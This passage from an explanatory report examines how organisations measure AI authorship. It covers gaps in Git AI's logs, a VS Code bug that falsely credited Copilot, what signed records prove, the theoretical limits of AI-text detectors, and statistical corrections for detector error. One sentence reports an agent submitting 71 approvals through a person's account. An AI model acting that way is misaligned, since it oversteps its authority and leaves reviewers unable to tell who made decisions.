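A direct test would copy Biro's design. Researchers would ask people to write something factual, then return it with an AI's corrections and a few planted changes of meaning, such as a missing "not" or a different date. They would count how many of the planted changes the writers reversed. Half the writers could see the changes marked and half only the clean text, since word processors and chatbots differ in whether they mark changes. Until someone runs this test, an organisation has no measured catch rate for human drafts revised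 by AI, a very common kind of mixed work, and no good reason to assume that a writer who accepts an AI's revision has checked it.

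## How accurate authorship records and detectors are

The calculations so far assume that somebody knows what the AI wrote. An organisation can find this out by keeping records during the work or by running a detector on the finished text. Both methods produce errors, which carry over into the organisation's statistics.

### How a log loses track of AI code

As described earlier, Git AI credits the person with changes that no agent reported. Suppose a programmer copies a 40-line function that an agent wrote and pastes it into another file. No agent reports the paste, so the next snapshot has 40 new lines that seem to be the programmer's own. (Current versions might class them as "unknown".)

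This was one of several problems in an early list, Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*. Its current list is different:

| What the programmer does | Early list | Current list |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and pastes AI lines | Attribution lost | Not mentioned |
| Undoes or redoes a change | Unreliable | Not mentioned |
| Accepts a completion with the Tab key | Not recorded | Not mentioned |
| Runs formatting software | Attribution lost | Kept |
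| Sets changes aside and restores them (`git stash`) | Attribution lost | Kept |
| Renames or moves a file with `git mv` | Attribution lost | Attribution lost |
| Substitutes one stored object for another (`git replace`) | Kept | Attribution lost |
| Squashes commits on a website such as GitHub | Needs extra software | Needs extra software |

Git AI has fixed some of these problems, but its explanation of how the tool works overstates the result. According to that explanation, attribution "is never lost" when programmers rework their commits, but `git mv` and `git replace` appear there among the known gaps. The entry for `git replace` is worse than it was in the early list, so either the feature broke or the early list was wrong. It's unclear whether Git AI fixed the three problems missing from the current list. Tab completions could matter a lot, because AI assistance supplied half of the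 code characters in Google's 2024 count.

Renaming is probably the most common remaining gap, because programmers move files whenever they reorganise a project. Rewriting a project's whole history is rarer but does more damage. A team might do it to remove a password that someone saved by mistake years ago. Every commit made since then gets a new identifier, but the notes stay attached to the old identifiers. According to Git AI, it doesn't track these bulk rewrites.

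Squashing combines several commits into one. If a programmer does this on a computer with Git AI installed, Git AI merges the notes. But if someone presses the "squash and merge" button on GitHub, the new commit is created on GitHub's servers, where Git AI isn't running, so the team needs the paid version or a separate script to transfer the notes.

Suppose a team merges 20 pull requests of 1,000 lines each, 800 of them by AI, and squashes half of the pull requests on the website without that script. It has notes for 10,000 lines, and 8,000 of those are AI lines. How it treats the other 10,000 decides the result:

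| Treatment of lines without a note | AI share |
|---|---|
| Count them as human | 8,000 ÷ 20,000 = 40% |
| Leave them out | 8,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80% |
| Give the full possible range | 40% to 90% |

Leaving out the work with missing notes gives the right answer here only because the AI wrote the same share of every pull request. If the team squashes agents' work more often than people's, the AI share calculated from the remaining notes will be too low. Without any information about the missing half, only the range is justified.

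Some AI code never enters the log. Git AI supports 12 agents that run on a programmer's own computer and 4 that run elsewhere, but it doesn't record code that a programmer pastes in from a chatbot in a web browser. It can also miss a supported agent's work if the agent creates files by running commands from outside the project's main folder.

These failures mostly make AI code look human, so the number of AI lines in a log is usually a minimum. The number of pull requests in which Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use is usually a minimum too, since they relied on traces that people can leave out. But a log can also credit the AI with too much. If an agent splits a long file in two, it pastes a person's old code into a new file, and the log would apparently count those unchanged lines as AI work.

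A team can test its own log in an afternoon. Someone pastes 20 AI-written lines into a new file, renames another file, squashes a pull request on the website, and checks what the tool recorded each time. This shows which of these actions distort the team's figures, but not how often programmers do them.

### When an editor credited Copilot with other people's work

Authorship records can wrongly credit AI. Attested Delivery reports that in spring 2026, Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, added the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to the messages of commits that Copilot had nothing to do with, even for programmers who had switched the AI features off. According to the paper, version 1.117 had turned the credit line on by default for all kinds of AI help. The paper quotes Microsoft's explanation that a bug missed in testing "attributed non-Copilot code completions to Copilot".

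Accounts conflict about which version of the editor returned the default to "off". Attested Delivery dates the change to version 1.118. But in the release notes for version 1.118 of Visual Studio Code (2026), dated 29 April, Microsoft announced that the editor would credit Copilot by default when programmers used its chat or agents. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Microsoft reversed the decision with version 1.119, which fits the 1.118 notes better. The notes for Visual Studio Code 1.119, dated 6 May, don't mention the reversal, so a statistician who relied on them would not know that the default had changed.

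The fault could mislabel enough commits to distort statistics substantially. Suppose a company's programmers make 1,000 commits a month, 300 of them with Copilot's help, and colleagues review 150 of those 300. If the editor wrongly credits Copilot on another 200 commits, 180 of which were reviewed, Copilot's apparent share of commits rises from 30% to 50%. The share of Copilot-credited commits that were reviewed rises from 50% to 66% (330 of 500). Once the setting is off by default, the number of credited commits could fall to almost zero, even though nobody has changed how they work.

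Correcting the record is also awkward. In *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, a project at 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, asks for the false line to be removed from one of its commits. A commit's identifier depends on its message, so correcting the message creates a new commit. Git AI can transfer its notes if a programmer amends the latest commit, but a company that removed false credits to Copilot from thousands of old messages in bulk would detach the notes, which are a more detailed record, from all of those commits.

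### What a signature proves

Attested Delivery recommends signing records of AI help, and its method shows both the value and the limits of a signature:

1. A programmer's computer has a setting that names the AI agent in use. When the programmer commits, a script adds an "Assisted-by" line with that name.
2. When the company builds its software, an automatic job collects these lines into a record.
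3. The job signs the record using an identity tied to the workflow (the automatic procedure), the project and the commit.

Anyone can later verify that this workflow made the record for this commit and that nobody has altered it since. This helps protect against a manager who wants to improve last year's figures, or an attacker who edits a commit message to hide something.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the history it covers is true or complete, as Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*. If the programmer never filled in the setting, the script adds no line, the job records no AI help, and the signature is still valid. Attested Delivery warns against trusting a "self-asserted string in a commit message" to identify who ran a build, yet its record of AI help consists of such strings.

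Signed approvals also can't show who made a decision. An agent submitted 71 approvals through Manji's account. Signatures would have proved that the approvals came from that account, which nobody doubted, but not whether Manji had made the decisions.

### The limit on detecting AI from the text alone

An organisation can run a detector on the finished text if no usable authorship record exists. Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, explains that no detector can be perfect as long as people and AI sometimes write the same things.

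Imagine a list of every possible letter. Each letter has one probability of coming from a person who sits down to write and another of coming from an AI. An ideal detector knows all these probabilities and picks the likelier source every time. It is still wrong whenever a letter came from the less likely source. How often that happens depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of probabilities:

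TV = ½ × the sum, over all texts, of |P(text if human) − P(text if AI)|

If people and AI write equal numbers of texts, then:

Highest possible accuracy = ½ + TV ÷ 2

A total variation distance (TV) of 0 means that people and AI write every text equally often, so no detector can do better than chance. A TV of 1 means that no text could come from both a person and an AI, so perfect detection is possible. At any value in between, even the best possible detector makes some errors.

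Here is a made-up case in which a detector can distinguish only three kinds of letter. The last two columns contain mixed work, one for each direction of editing:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person, then AI proofreading | AI, then a person's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty, with slips | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Plain and formal | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Polished | 20% | 60% | 25% | 45% |
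| TV from "person alone" | | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Highest accuracy in telling it from "person alone" | | 70% | 55% | 65% |

The best detector labels chatty letters as human, polished letters as AI, and plain letters as either with equal probability. It correctly labels 65% of the letters people wrote and 75% of those the AI wrote, for an average of 70%.

AI proofreading changes people's letters only slightly, so the best possible accuracy falls to 55%. A person's edits also make AI drafts harder to tell from human letters, though less so in this example. Separating edited AI drafts from unedited ones would also be difficult, with a best possible accuracy of 57.5%, because the total variation distance between them is only 0.15.

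The numbers are invented, but light edits by an AI cause the same problem in real texts. If an AI changes the dose in a nurse's leaflet, the nurse could easily have written the new sentence, so a detector given only the leaflet has almost no evidence of the edit.

The formula assumes equal numbers of human and AI texts. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the actual mix. If people write 95% of an office's letters, a program that labels every letter "human" is 95% accurate but never finds any AI work.

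Longer texts usually give a detector more evidence, and Schnell shows that extra text can't make the ideal detector worse. But extra text doesn't always help, and earlier work he cites found that paraphrasing can make AI text much harder to detect.

Code is difficult to attribute because many short lines, such as `return fee`, have an obvious wording that anyone might use. Formatting software makes this worse by removing differences in spacing that a detector could have used to distinguish a programmer's version of a function from an AI's. In the formula, applying the same processing to both sources' code can lower the TV or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A detector might do better on a whole program, which contains more choices, such as how to divide the work into functions. That would be of limited use for a pull request in which an AI changed three lines.

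The limit applies to evidence from the text alone. A log adds evidence about how the text was produced. A watermark, a hidden statistical signal that an AI's maker builds into its output, makes AI text easier to distinguish from human text. An instructor can also ask a student to defend an argument or apply it to a new example. Schnell thinks this is often the better test, since many instructors want to know whether the student understands the essay. This test resembles the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

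### What tests on real texts have found

In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written in English as a second language for the TOEFL test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays. The average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now contributed to them. They traced much of this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Several early detectors treated predictable prose as a sign of AI, but people writing in a second language often choose common words too.

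Whether the 11.6% of revised essays that were flagged count as errors depends on the attribution rule. If the person who first wrote an essay remains its author, the flags are false alarms, and the detectors were more accurate on revised essays than on untouched ones. If any AI contribution makes an essay AI work, the flags are correct, but the detectors missed 88.4% of the AI essays. Under this second rule, a flag was evidence against AI involvement, because the detectors flagged untouched essays five times as often as revised ones.

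These detectors date from 2023, and the result may not hold for current ones. Even then, detectors could do much better on familiar material. Schnell contrasts Liang's study with one by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. They reported that their detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. A housing office might also get good results from a detector trained on its own letters, but it would have to retest the detector after switching to a new AI model or after its staff started editing drafts differently.

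Researchers have also changed the task to suit mixed text. *HACo-Det* (2025) reviews earlier approaches. Gao and colleagues (2024) added a third class, "Mixtext", for texts that a person and an AI had both worked on. Others looked for the point where a machine takes over from a person, or for sentences that an AI had paraphrased. Finding a single switch suits an essay that a student starts and a chatbot finishes, but not a letter that the two pass back and forth.

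*HACo-Det* starts from human texts, creates co-written versions and labels them by word and by sentence. It tests detectors on the kinds of text they were trained on and on unfamiliar kinds. The second test is closer to the conditions an office would face if it bought a general-purpose detector.

The total of Bao and colleagues' word-level scores rises when an AI edits a text further, falls when people edit an AI's text, and hardly changes when people edit human text. The last result matters because a detector whose score changed with every edit would misclassify ordinary human revision as AI involvement.

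The fall after human editing is a problem for oversight statistics, even though the detector is working as intended. Human edits usually lower EditLens scores too, so a detector with a fixed cut-off will miss more of the drafts that people edited. Editors can also remove some of the clues without checking any facts, just by deleting words they dislike. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found that "consequently" appeared about 21 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing, and "additionally" about 6 times as often.

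Detectors can do well when a human or an AI wrote the whole text, as Pangram's did in the experiments by Rajendhran and colleagues. But before trusting any reported accuracy, a statistician should find out what the testers counted as "AI". Schnell points out that the labels in a detector's training data already reduce a complicated history to one word. If AI-proofread essays are labeled human in the training data, the detector will learn to classify them as human, and its makers can truthfully report few errors, but an office that counts every AI revision would find many errors in the same detector's results.

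### Correcting a count for known errors

A detector that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of the total, provided that its error rates are known. Two rates are enough when there are only two classes. Sensitivity is the share of AI items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human items that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged items are a mixture of AI items it caught and human items it flagged by mistake:

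Flagged share = true AI share × sensitivity + (1 − true AI share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

True AI share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 60% of an office's documents, and tests have shown that it catches 90% of AI documents and clears 95% of human ones. The corrected share of AI documents is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 ÷ 0.85, or about 65%. In 1,000 documents, that would be about 647 by AI and 353 by people. The detector would flag about 582 of the AI documents and 18 of the human ones, for a total of 600.

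The correction estimates how many documents the AI wrote, not which ones. It is also only as good as the two rates. Here is the same 60% with other values:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 65% |
| 90% | 85% | 60% |
| 70% | 95% | 85% |

The case in the last row could easily occur with mixed work. If the detector's makers measured the 90% detection rate on unedited AI text, but staff edit most drafts and the detector catches only 70% of the AI drafts it checks, the office will report 65% when the true figure is 85%.

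Small tests add more uncertainty. If the 90% sensitivity was measured on 100 known AI documents, the real sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, which puts the corrected share between about 61% and 71%. The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. If a detector with these rates flags only 3% of documents, the corrected share is −2%, which suggests that the specificity is wrong for this office or that chance has affected a small sample.

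### How detector errors change review coverage

A detector's flags are least reliable when AI work is rare. In one of Schnell's examples, people wrote 99% of 10,000 essays, and the detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are AI work. If AI had written half the essays, 95% of the flagged ones would be AI work.

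Now suppose these are office documents, and colleagues reviewed 40% of the AI documents and 80% of the human ones:

| | All documents | Reviewed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 7,960 |
| Written by AI | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged as AI | 590 | 434 |

Actual coverage is 40%, but coverage among the flagged documents is 74% (434 of 590). Most of the flagged documents are well-reviewed human work.

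The office can fix this by applying the correction to each column separately. The flagged share is 5.9% of all documents and about 5.45% of the reviewed ones. After correction, these shares become 1% and 0.5%, or 100 and 40 documents, which gives the right coverage of 40%. With real data, there would be so many false alarms that chance alone could move the corrected count of 40 to almost anything between 0 and 80, so the office would do better to check the flagged documents by hand.

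The correction also assumes that the detector has the same error rates on reviewed and unreviewed documents. That is doubtful if reviewers edit the drafts, because human edits make AI drafts harder to detect. The detector would then miss more of the reviewed drafts than of the others, and even the corrected coverage would be too low. An office could reduce this problem by measuring the detector's sensitivity separately on edited and unedited drafts from its own staff.

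### Why a mixed class needs more than an accuracy figure

With two classes, an AI document that the detector misses can only end up as "human". A third class for mixed work gives every error two possible destinations. Suppose a detector sorts 1,000 documents like this:

| Label | Human (300) | Mixed (400) | AI (300) | Total with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 270 | 120 | 6 | 396 |
| Mixed | 24 | 240 | 54 | 318 |
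| AI | 6 | 40 | 240 | 286 |

The detector correctly labels 90% of the human documents, 60% of the mixed ones and 80% of the AI ones. It mislabels 120 mixed documents as human and 40 as AI. A second detector could have the same three accuracy rates but mislabel 40 mixed documents as human and 120 as AI. It would then report 366 AI documents instead of 286. Readers couldn't distinguish the two detectors by their published accuracy, or correct their counts without knowing how many documents of each type received each wrong label.

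The correction therefore needs all nine rates in the table. The number of documents labelled "AI" is 2% of the human documents plus 10% of the mixed ones plus 80% of the AI ones. The other two labels give similar equations, and solving all three together gives an estimate of the true numbers. This fails if two classes receive each label at nearly the same rates, because the equations then barely distinguish them. Lightly proofread human text is likely to cause this problem.

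A detector's error rates for mixed work also depend on whether a person edited an AI draft or an AI revised a human one. Suppose a detector correctly labels 80% of AI drafts that people edited, but only 40% of human drafts that an AI revised. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would recognise 60% of mixed work. In an office where four in five mixed documents are human drafts revised by an AI, it would recognise only 48%. If the office used the test's rate to correct its statistics, the result would be wrong even if the test was accurate. The office would need separate error rates for the two kinds of mixed work. With purely human and purely AI work, that makes four classes and a table of 16 rates.
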